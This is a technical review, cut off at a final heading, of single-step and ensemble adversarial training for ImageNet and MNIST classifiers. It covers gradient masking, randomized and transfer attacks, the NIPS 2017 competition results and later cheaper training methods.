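The attack accounts for most of the compute in adversarial training, so attacking with one gradient step instead of ten makes training much faster. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used single-step attacks to bring adversarial training to ImageNet, when earlier work had stayed with small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. The resulting network was almost as accurate on attacked photographs as on clean ones. Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, then showed in a 2018 conference paper that much of this protection was illusory.

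### One gradient per image on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 50 machines that each handled 32 images at a time. They replaced half the images in every batch with attacked versions. A one-step attack on 16 of 32 images raises the number of forward-backward passes from 32 to 48. The twenty-step attack they used for testing would have raised it to 352, about seven times as many as the one-step attack. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, but this took a lot of computation and did not improve robustness. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

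They also decided against FGSM as the training attack. A network trained on FGSM images labelled 87.0% of FGSM test images correctly at a radius of 16 brightness levels out of 255, but only 76.6% of clean ones. An attack should not make pictures easier to label. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and the network had apparently picked up on traces of that label in the altered pixels, an effect they called label leaking. They therefore switched to an attack that never touches the correct label, the one-step least-likely-class method, or Step-LL:

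x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

Here y_LL is the label that the network scores lowest for x. The minus sign moves the image in the direction that makes this label more probable.

Training on Step-LL raised accuracy against Step-LL at radius 16 from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered clean accuracy only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Against the twenty-step version of the same attack, the defended network was 1.5% accurate and the undefended one 0.7%. So an attacker with the weights could still defeat the defended network almost every time, as Kurakin and colleagues reported.

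They were more hopeful about defending against attackers without the weights. Among four ordinarily trained networks, the twenty-step images that fooled one network fooled another only 9% to 15% of the time, compared with 47% to 59% for FGSM images. The twenty-step attacks that broke the defended network therefore transferred badly, and the network seemed to withstand FGSM, which transferred well. They concluded that the defence gave "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks.

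This argument has a gap because the 73.9% came from one-step attacks computed on the defended network itself, whereas a black-box attacker computes them on another network. The conclusion holds only if a network that withstands one-step attacks computed on itself also withstands those computed on other networks.

### Two ways to make the single-step loss small

Tramèr and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that assumption before they tested it. Single-step training replaces the largest loss inside the perturbation set with the loss at whatever point the one-step attack returns:

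min over θ of E [ L(θ, x_FGSM(θ), y) ], where x_FGSM(θ) = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The weights θ determine how well the network labels the attacked image. They also determine which attacked image it gets, because the attack follows the network's gradient.

The attacked image lies inside the perturbation set, so its loss can never exceed the largest loss in the set:

L(θ, x_FGSM(θ), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

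If the right-hand side is close to zero, so is the left, and the network labels every allowed version of the image correctly. This is the intended solution. But the left-hand side can also be close to zero while the right-hand side stays large, if the gradient at the image points in a direction that doesn't fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate global minimum, in which the training loss is as low as it can be but the network is still easy to fool.

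For example, suppose an image has a single pixel value, which the attacker can shift by up to 0.1. The loss is 5 at a shift of −0.1, falls steadily to zero at no shift, and stays at zero for all positive shifts. FGSM would follow the slope left to −0.1 and find the loss of 5. But if the loss rose very slightly to the right within 0.001 of the original value, FGSM would follow that slope to +0.1 and find a loss of about zero. The training loss would then be almost zero, even though a shift of −0.1 would still produce a loss of 5.

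A linear classifier cannot bend its loss sharply close to the training images, so the two sides of the inequality are always equal. The degenerate solution needs a model that can, such as a deep network.

Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate solution to reward hacking, the AI safety term for an agent that scores highly on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. The comparison fits in that the trainer wants a small worst-case loss but can only reward a small loss at one computed point, and the network's weights control that point. This failure differs from plain overfitting. A network that had merely memorized what one-step attacks look like would label those images correctly, but the images would still be strong enough to fool other networks, whereas in the degenerate case the attack itself produces weaker images.

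The inequality proves that such a degenerate solution can exist, but not that training reaches it. Each update treats the attacked image as fixed, so no update optimizes for that solution. Whether real networks reach it has to be measured.

### How the one-step attack weakened

Tramèr and colleagues took the adversarially trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues and trained an Inception ResNet v2 in the same way. They compared each with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

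The first experiment measured how much of the worst-case loss Step-LL reaches. The true maximum is unknown, so the loss found by a multi-step attack was used in its place. On 1,000 random test images, Step-LL reached an average of 19% of that loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training lowered the share from 17% to 8%.

The 19% and 7% figures are ratios, and a lower ratio means a weaker attack. This is easy to misread because Tramèr and colleagues write that the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, which would make 7% the better attack. They also report a ratio of 0% for some adversarially trained networks on MNIST, which they present as evidence of a degraded attack.

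A multi-step attack can miss the true worst case but cannot exceed it, so using it to estimate the maximum can only raise the ratios. The comparison between the two networks would mislead only if the multi-step attack worked much less well on the ordinary network than on the defended one. That is unlikely, since multi-step attacks of this kind fool ordinary Inception networks more than 99% of the time.

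A falling ratio could still mean only that the network has learned to label one-step images. The direction of the attack gives better evidence. Tramèr and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the changes made by the one-step and multi-step attacks, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the defended one. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as an ImageNet image typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, so the one-step attack on the defended network was still slightly aligned with the multi-step attack, but much less than on the ordinary network.

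The loss was steeper near the images on the defended network than on the ordinary one, with the average gradient length rising from 0.10 to 0.17. This rules out a flat loss surface as the reason the gradient was useless. A flat surface would have been a much more welcome finding, because a robust network's loss should hardly change near an image. Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual photographs, moving along the network's own gradient in one direction and along an attack borrowed from another Inception network in the other. The loss curved sharply close to the photograph, and the slope there was a poor guide to the loss farther out.

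*Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses* also took 500 correctly labelled photographs and looked for mutually perpendicular changes, each aligned as closely as possible with the gradient, that would flip the label. At radii of 10/256 and above, about 80% of the photographs had no such change on the defended Inception v3, so a tester relying on the gradient would have declared them safe. Most of the remaining photographs had more than 90.

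The clearest sign that the attack itself had weakened is that images computed on the defended network fooled other networks less often. The ordinary Inception ResNet v2 mislabels 19.6% of clean photographs. Its error rate rose to 38.0% on Step-LL images computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but only to 30.8% on those computed on the defended Inception v3. Inception ResNet v2 had never trained on any attack, so its own resistance can't explain the smaller increase. The defended network had become a worse source of adversarial examples, which memorizing attack patterns would not explain.

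### Attacks from other networks

Every attack in the next table has a radius of 16/256, and each figure is the share of test images that the network mislabels. The transferred attack is the strongest of the Step-LL attacks computed on the other networks in the experiment, which also included Inception v4.

| Network under attack | Clean images | Step-LL, computed on the network itself | Step-LL, transferred | Step-LL after a random step | Two-step attack |
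|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Ordinary networks are most vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients, but adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable to attacks computed from another network. The adversarially trained Inception v3 mislabels 26.6% of images under an attack computed from its own gradient and 36.3% under an attack computed from Inception v4, an unrelated network.

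The true worst-case error is therefore at least 36.3%, and the 26.6% figure is lower because the attack was weak. This problem, called gradient masking, also affected many other defences of the period. Tramèr and colleagues advised researchers to always test a defence with both kinds of attack.

How much protection the defence gives depends on the attack. The ordinary and defended Inception v3 networks both had 22.0% error on clean photographs. White-box attacks, computed from each network's own weights, added 47.6 points to the ordinary network's error and 4.6 to the defended one's, a reduction of about 90%. Black-box attacks, computed on Inception v4, added 21.8 and 14.3 points, a reduction of about a third. The defence did help against black-box attacks, but far less than one would expect from its white-box results, and the hope of black-box robustness was based on those results.

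In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, multi-step attacks transferred less often than one-step attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues had argued. But Kurakin and colleagues were wrong about the one-step attacks, which transferred well and also worked.

### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading slope is confined to the immediate surroundings of the photograph, an attacker can move away before measuring it. Tramèr and colleagues turned this into an attack called R+FGSM:

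1. Move every pixel value up or down by α, with the direction chosen at random: x′ = x + α·sign(N), where N is a list of random draws from a normal distribution.
2. Compute the gradient at x′ and spend the rest of the allowance on it: x″ = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)).
3. Clip any value that has left the range 0 to 1.

The total change never exceeds α + (ε − α) = ε, so the attack stays in the perturbation set. It needs only one gradient. The ImageNet version, R+Step-LL, replaces the second step with a step towards the least likely label. Tramèr and colleagues set α to ε/2 in both attacks.

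With that setting, each pixel value moves by ε/2 in a random direction and then by ε/2 in the direction given by the gradient. The two moves cancel for about half the values in the image, leaving them unchanged, and the other values end up ε away from the original.

On a linear classifier, R+FGSM would be weaker than FGSM with the same radius. The random moves mostly cancel out in the score, and the gradient step lowers it by (ε/2)‖w‖₁, half of what FGSM achieves. The same would be true of deep networks if they were close to linear around their images.

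Adding a random step made the attack stronger on all the networks in the table, including the ordinary ones. This suggests that even an ordinary network's loss is less regular close to an image than a short distance away. The random step raised the error by about 10 points on the ordinary Inception v3, from 69.6% to 80.0%, and by about 38 points on the defended one, from 26.6% to 64.8%. In the one-pixel example, a random move of 0.05 goes left half the time and lands beyond the wrinkle, where the slope leads straight to the loss of 5.

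The randomized attack also beat a two-step attack, which reached only 58.3% on the defended Inception v3. This result is more striking because the two-step attack computes two gradients, and multi-step attacks normally win easily. Both attacks compute their last gradient some distance from the photograph, but they get there differently. The randomized attack first moves in a random direction. The two-step attack follows the gradient at the photograph, which on this network leads to a harmless point, and it has used part of its allowed perturbation by the time it computes the second gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradients next to the image were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

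That conclusion holds for one network. On the defended Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack caused a higher error rate than the randomized one (41.6% against 37.5%), as it did on both ordinary networks. The random step still raised the error rate from 21.4% to 37.5%, so the gradient at the photograph was masked but retained some useful information.

R+Step-LL is mainly useful to an attacker who has the weights. When Tramèr and colleagues computed it on Inception v4 and sent the images to the defended Inception v3, the error was 31.4%, compared with 36.3% for plain Step-LL, so black-box attackers do better without the random step. With access to the weights, R+Step-LL takes little compute and helps check whether a white-box score reflects real robustness.

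### Which networks the result covers

The ImageNet evidence comes from two Inception-family networks trained with the same attack and the same range of radii. Tramèr and colleagues added five small MNIST networks, trained on FGSM at a radius of 0.3. They computed the attack from the network's predicted label to avoid label leaking. The ratio in the table is again the one-step loss divided by the loss that a strong multi-step attack finds, and the last three columns give the adversarially trained network's error.

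| MNIST network | Ratio, ordinary network | Ratio, adversarially trained | FGSM | R+FGSM | Strongest transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, convolutional, with input dropout | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C, convolutional, different activation function | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
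| D, fully connected | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

Four of the five networks repeat the ImageNet pattern. Network D is the closest to a linear classifier, and its ratio is the highest both before and after adversarial training, which fits the argument that the degenerate solution requires curvature. It still mislabelled nearly half of the test digits under R+FGSM.

The exception is network B with input dropout, which here blanked a random fifth of the pixels during training. Its own FGSM attack remained the strongest of the three, so the network's white-box score was not misleading in this test. Tramèr and colleagues think the blanking varied the attacks used in training, much as a random first step would. Input dropout helped networks A, C and D only marginally, and Tramèr and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet experiments because other researchers had found that it lowers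 accuracy there considerably. Single-step training can evidently avoid the degenerate solution, but in 2018 nobody could predict for which networks it would.

The 2018 experiments are also weak evidence about single-step training at small radii. The ImageNet tests used a radius of 16/256, where a linear approximation is less accurate than at today's smaller radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained on ImageNet with FGSM at 2/255 and 4/255 and saw no collapse.

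Tramèr and colleagues also examined their networks only after training, so their results don't show when the attack stopped working. Later researchers who followed training step by step found an abrupt change, now called catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saw the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fall from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches on CIFAR-10. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a robust state to a collapsed one. Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value. This is direct evidence that the single-step training loss barely distinguishes the two solutions. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the attack lowers the loss on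 a few training images even before the collapse.

### Training on the randomized attack

If a random step exposes the masking, adding one during training might also prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by training network A on R+FGSM images for 100 epochs. The network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. The random step made the training attack stronger, but not strong enough to make the network robust to PGD. High accuracy against the training attack was again weak evidence of robustness to the rest of the perturbation set.

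The 18.0% comes from a single network, and results vary widely between runs. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) repeated the recipe with ten random seeds and got an average PGD accuracy of 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so some runs must have ended up fairly robust and others hardly robust at all. When they drew the starting point uniformly from the whole perturbation set and took a gradient step of size ε instead of ε/2, accuracy rose to 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. That is close to the 89.90% they measured for a network trained on 40-step PGD.

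The 2018 failure therefore depended partly on how the random step was drawn, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged in a 2020 note added to their paper that a well-tuned single-step attack can work. Their remedy in 2018 was to compute some of the training attacks on other networks with fixed weights, instead of always using the gradient of the network being trained.

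## Experiments of 2018: training on attacks from other models

A network in training cannot weaken attacks that come from other networks with fixed weights. Tramèr and colleagues built a method on this idea and called it ensemble adversarial training, though it produces a single classifier. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, study a different technique, in which several classifiers combine their outputs to label each image.

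### One training step

The trainer first collects a few networks that have already finished ordinary training and freezes their weights. Each batch then goes through three steps:

1. Choose at random which network supplies the attack: one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
2. Compute Step-LL images from that network's gradient and replace half of the clean images in the batch with them.
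3. Update the network in training on the whole batch, leaving the fixed networks as they are.

In the earlier one-pixel example, a fixed network would not share the wrinkle that misled FGSM, so its gradient may well point to the harmful shift of −0.1. If it does, the training loss includes the loss of 5 at that shift, which the network in training can reduce only by labelling the shifted image correctly.

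However, these attacks don't adapt to the network being trained. PGD searches for changes that fool the network in its current state, whereas a fixed network produces the same change to a given image in every epoch, even if that change stopped working long ago. The method therefore relies on attacks transferring between networks. If changes that fool one network usually fool others, the fixed networks' attacks come reasonably close to the worst case for the network in training.

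Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks in this way, two Inception v3 networks and an Inception ResNet v2. The first Inception v3 had two fixed networks, an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. The second had the same two plus an Inception ResNet v2. The fixed networks for the Inception ResNet v2 were an ordinary Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception ResNet v2. They held back Inception v4 and two other ResNets for testing.

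### Cheaper batches, longer training

A fixed network's gradient at a given training image never changes, so the trainer can compute it once and store it. With two fixed networks, only every third batch needs a new attack. Standard single-step adversarial training, which attacks half of each batch, takes 1.5 forward-backward passes per image, compared with about 1.17 for ensemble adversarial training with stored gradients.

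Inception v3 needed 280 epochs with the ensemble method, compared with 187 for the standard single-step version. Multiplying the passes per image in each epoch by the number of epochs gives about 327 passes per training image for the ensemble method and 280 for the standard one. The ensemble method would therefore need about 16% more compute, even without counting the compute used to produce the stored gradients.

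Tramèr and colleagues kept all the networks in memory instead of storing the gradients, and halved the batch on each machine from 32 images to 16 to make room. If a pass through a fixed network takes about as much computation as a pass through the trained one, their run took about 420 passes per image, or 50% more than standard training. They attributed the slow convergence to the harder images and the smaller batches, so larger batches might have reduced the difference. The slowdown was smaller for Inception ResNet v2, which trained for 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for a baseline model.

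Either way, the method is far cheaper than training on the twenty-step attack, which would take 11 passes per image.

### Error under transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues tested each network against 20 transferred attacks at a radius of 16/256. They ran five search methods, including FGSM, R+Step-LL and PGD, on each of the three held-back networks and on all three together. The last column gives the error under the most damaging of the 20 attacks.

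| Network | Clean images | Step-LL, computed on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, standard single-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
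| Inception ResNet v2, standard single-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with three fixed networks lowered the worst error on transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4% and raised clean error by 2.2 points. For Inception ResNet v2, the worst error on transferred attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, and clean error rose by only 0.4 points. Much of the remaining error is misclassification that occurs even without an attack. The error that the worst attack added to clean error fell from 18.8 points to 9.2 for Inception v3 and from 14.7 points to 6.8 for Inception ResNet v2.

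Most of the benefit came from using any fixed networks, and adding more helped little. The third fixed network lowered Inception v3's error under transferred attacks by 0.6 points, but it raised the error under the network's own Step-LL attack from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the rise to the network itself producing a smaller share of the training attacks, a quarter instead of a third. The network trained with three fixed networks is also the only defended one in the table with a higher error under its own attack than under any transferred one, as one would expect if its gradients accurately showed how to increase its loss.

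Other measurements also suggest less gradient masking. On the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, Step-LL produced 13% and 18% as much loss as a multi-step attack, compared with 7% after standard single-step adversarial training and 19% on the ordinary network. For Inception ResNet v2, the ratio rose from 8% after single-step adversarial training to 14% after ensemble training. A two-step attack again beat R+Step-LL on these networks, which means that a first step from the photograph along the gradient had become more useful than one in a random direction.

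The networks were still vulnerable to attackers who had their weights. Tramèr and colleagues report that multi-step attacks and R+Step-LL, computed on the networks themselves, caused about as many errors as on the standard single-step network, where R+Step-LL had produced a 64.8% error rate. They argued that these attacks matter to a black-box attacker only if they transfer reliably, and FGSM was the strongest of the transferred attacks. They did not consider attackers who query the target.

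Results on MNIST were more mixed. Training on attacks from three fixed networks reduced the worst error across 12 transferred attacks from 29.3% to 14.5% on one convolutional network and from 10.8% to 6.5% on another. The error barely changed on the network with input dropout, which had never shown much masking. On the fully connected network, training with one fixed network raised the worst error from 32.5% to 38.6%, while training with three lowered it from 32.5% to 29.8%.

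### The NIPS 2017 competition

Independent attackers soon tested the method. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. Some teams submitted attack programs and others submitted classifiers. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret photographs, with a radius drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 for each batch of 100, and then ran every classifier on the results. The attack programs could not query the classifiers they would face. A classifier's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

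Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3%, while the next entry scored 89.9%. The photographs were deliberately easy, and the network labelled 97.9% of the clean ones correctly. They then published the network, so attackers could compute gradients on it, and many defenders built on it. The final round had 107 defences.

| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
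|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denoising network in front of four classifiers | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding in front of the published network | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Random changes to the image in front of the published network | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | The published network alone | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The average hides failures. It covers 145 attacks, so a defence that drops from 95% to 12% under one of them loses less than 0.6 points. A real attacker would use the attack that works, so the last column is the better guide to security. The highest score there was 53.6%, and the defence that achieved it ranked only 24th.

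The published network's 1.9% presumably came from an attack that used its weights, which fits the white-box weakness that Tramèr and colleagues had reported. The final was therefore no longer a black-box test for this network, and its fall from first place to 56th is weak evidence of how it would do against attackers without the weights.

Tramèr and colleagues observed that defences built on ensemble adversarial training held up better against their worst attack than the winner did. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the winner averaged the outputs of four classifiers, two of which were also ensemble-trained, according to the winning team's 2017 paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. Random changes to the input may also have helped the 24th-placed defence more than its underlying network did.

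### A bound for future attackers

Tramèr and colleagues also proved a theorem about attackers that training did not include. It borrows from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and then face another. Let A₁, …, A_k be the attacks from the k fixed networks, and A* the future attack. Each stands for a distribution of attacked images with their correct labels. H is the family of networks that training chooses from, and h is any network in it. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

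R(h, A*) ≤ R̂(h, A_train) + disc(A_train, A*) + 2R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/ρ)/N))

R(h, A*) is the network's expected loss under the future attack, and R̂(h, A_train) is its average loss on the N attacked training images. The last two terms account for N being finite. R_N(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well networks in H can fit random labels, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. For simplicity, the theorem leaves out the clean images and the attacks computed on the network being trained.

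The remaining term, the discrepancy, measures how different the future attack is from the training attacks:

disc(A_train, A*) = (1/k) Σᵢ max over h₁, h₂ in H of | P_Aᵢ[h₁ = h₂] − P_A*[h₁ = h₂] |

P_Aᵢ[h₁ = h₂] is the share of images from attack i on which networks h₁ and h₂ return the same label. For each attack i, the gap is the largest difference, over all pairs of networks in H, between how often the pair agrees under attack i and how often it agrees under the future attack. The discrepancy is the average of these gaps over the k attacks.

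Agreement matters because accuracy is a special case of it. If h₂ labels every attacked image correctly, the share of images on which h₁ agrees with h₂ is the accuracy of h₁, so the drop in h₁'s accuracy from attack i to the future attack cannot exceed the gap.

Suppose one fixed network mislabels 6% of the attacked training images and the sampling terms add 2 points. If no pair's agreement changes by more than 10 points between the two attacks, the future error is at most 6 + 10 + 2 = 18%. But if H contains even one pair that agrees on 97% of the images from the training attack and only 5% of those from the future attack, the discrepancy is at least 0.92. The bound is then at least 6 + 92 + 2 = 100%, which guarantees nothing because no classifier's error can exceed 100%.

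That one pair makes the bound uninformative even if training would never produce either network. Deep networks are very flexible, and if one can tell from traces in the pixels which attack altered an image, it can copy another network's labels on images from one attack and contradict them on images from the other. The discrepancy may then be close to 1 even when the two attacks are about equally effective against every network that anyone would use.

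A defender also cannot estimate P_A*[h₁ = h₂] in advance, because that requires images from the future attack, which are unavailable when the attacker is unknown. Once the attack exists, the defender can run it on the network and measure the error directly, which makes the bound unnecessary.

The theorem therefore formalizes the intuition that robustness carries over to attackers who resemble the training attacks. The future attack does not have to stay within the ℓ∞ limit, but a different kind of change, like the rotated digits that Tramèr and colleagues tested separately, could make the discrepancy large. They wrote that stronger formal guarantees "appear out of reach" for tasks the size of ImageNet, and they relied on experiments instead.

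### Stronger transfer attacks on the published networks

Those experiments tested the attacks available at the time. Tramèr and colleagues had published their networks, so designers of new transfer attacks used them as standard targets, and attacks improved quickly.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, asked why multi-step attacks transferred so badly. They argued that such an attack follows every small irregularity in the loss of the network it is computed on, and so overfits to that network much as a classifier can overfit to its training images. Their remedy was to accumulate the gradients:

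g_new = μ·g_old + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, then x_new = x + α·sign(g_new)

Here ∇L is the gradient at the current image x, and μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. At the best value, μ = 1, the attack adds up all the gradients so far, each scaled to the same size.

The tests used 1,000 photographs that all the networks labelled correctly, at a radius of 16/255. Attacks computed on a single ordinary network still fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on at most 15.7% of the images. Attacks computed on six networks together, including the ensemble-trained ones other than the target, fooled the three published networks on 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the images. Without momentum, the same attack fooled them on 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9%.

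The 2017 attack used similarly defended networks as sources, which an attacker might not have. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) needed only four ordinary networks as sources. Dong, Pang and colleagues noticed that defended networks rely on different regions of a picture than ordinary ones do, so a change tuned to the exact regions an ordinary network uses may fail to fool a defended one.

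They looked for a change that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be expensive, since a 15 × 15 grid of shifts has 225 of them. But a convolutional network responds almost identically to an image and to a copy shifted by a few pixels, so the gradient for the copy is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging the shifted gradients amounts to blurring a single gradient, and the one-step version of the attack becomes

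x′ = x + ε·sign(W ∗ ∇L)

where W ∗ stands for blurring with a 15 × 15 kernel. The table shows how often each attack fooled the published networks, again at a radius of 16/255.

| Attack, computed on four ordinary networks | Inception v3, two fixed networks | Inception v3, three fixed networks | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| Multi-step with momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
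| Multi-step with random resizing and padding | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| The same, with the blurred gradient | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The last attack also fooled the competition-winning denoiser on 82.6% of the images, and it averaged 82% over eight defences. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, the most damaging of 20 transferred attacks caused 27.0% error on Inception ResNet v2, including images the model misclassified without any attack. The figures are not directly comparable because the newer test used photographs from the competition's development set, but the gap is too wide for the choice of photographs to explain.

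The threat model had not changed. The attackers still could not see the target's weights or query it, and they stayed within essentially the radius used in training, but they searched the same set of perturbations more effectively. The 2018 results therefore largely showed robustness to the transfer attacks known at the time.

### Do networks trained on multi-step attacks fare better?

A later benchmark, *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), ran 14 black-box attacks on ImageNet networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with the customary perturbation limit of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images but one with standard multi-step adversarial training on only 2.9%. No other pure transfer attack did better on the defended network.

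AutoAttack, which uses the network's weights, changed its label on 43.8% of the images, so the low transfer rate does not make this network safe. Square, an attack that only queries the target, succeeded on 16.1%. Transfer attacks found a small fraction of the adversarial examples that existed. The radius was also a quarter as large as for the networks of 2018, and the training attack took several steps, so comparing the networks does not separate the effects of these two differences.

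At the larger radius of 16/255, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. Among attacks that alter the gradient calculation or transform the image, success rates ranged from 39.7% to 60.9% against an adversarially trained network and from 7.5% to 90.6% against an ordinary vision transformer. The 39.7% minimum is probably high largely because the success rate counts every wrong label, including those the network gives without any attack. Several newer attacks, which their designers had compared with weak baselines, did no better than older ones.

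### Robust networks as sources of attacks

An attacker can also choose a defended network as the surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially and paired them with ordinary versions. They used free adversarial training, which needs less compute because it reuses each batch several times and computes both the attack and the weight update in the same backward pass.

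The transfer experiment used only 24 networks because testing every pair would have taken too much compute. Four small architectures served as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack was a multi-step method with momentum at a radius of 16/255, on 2,000 ImageNet images. Each figure is the targets' average accuracy over 32 pairs, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

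| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced more damaging attacks on both kinds of target, and the difference was very large when the target was also adversarially trained. Each column is a fair comparison of the surrogates because the targets are the same. The rows are harder to interpret because adversarially trained networks usually start with lower clean accuracy. Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could give attackers a supply of effective surrogates.

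Djilani and colleagues found that, at 4/255, switching to a robust surrogate raised attack success against robust targets by about 6.4 percentage points on average. One attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 8.2% on a strong vision transformer. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, however, the robust surrogate lowered success by about 35 points. According to Djilani and colleagues, *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, had already found that attacks transfer better between networks with similar training.

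The two studies differ in radius, attack and surrogate robustness, so their figures don't show which difference causes the disagreement. Attacks that follow a robust network's gradient tend to need larger, more visible changes, and a radius of 4/255 may be too small to allow them.

The fixed networks in ensemble adversarial training were all ordinary ones, which both later studies found to be weaker sources of attacks on a defended network than other defended networks. Tramèr and colleagues had little choice, because the defended ImageNet networks available came from single-step training, and their masked gradients made them poor sources. Multi-step training produces better sources, but it had not yet worked at that scale.

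## Controlled comparisons of cheaper training methods

Researchers soon applied multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet, but on equipment that few groups had. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mentions a run with 30-step attacks that used 128 GPUs and took 31 times the compute of ordinary training. Researchers have since looked for ways to get similar robustness from far fewer passes through the network.

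### One gradient for the image and the weights

A K-step attack needs K + 1 passes per batch because the trainer uses each pass for only one purpose. Yet the backward pass that updates the weights already carries the gradient back to the first layer. Extending it one layer further, to the pixels, gives the attacker's gradient at almost no extra cost. "Free" adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses both gradients:

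1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the altered batch x + δ, and keep the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
2. Update the weights to lower the loss. Then add ε·sign(g) to δ to raise it, where g is the pixel gradient, and clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the same batch m times, then hand δ to the next batch as its starting point.

The repeats give each image several attack steps, as PGD does, but the weights change between steps. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

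On CIFAR-10 with eight repeats, the method took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training of the same network. The resulting network was 46.8% accurate under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained in under 50 hours on one workstation with four Nvidia P100 cards. With four repeats, it reached 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% under PGD at 2/255, which is half the radius usually used today.

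Repeating batches lowers clean accuracy, which fell on ImageNet from 71.2% with two repeats to 58.1% with eight. At 4/255, conventional two-step PGD training reached 36.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 31.9% for free training, but it took 3.5 times as long.

### A single step from a random start

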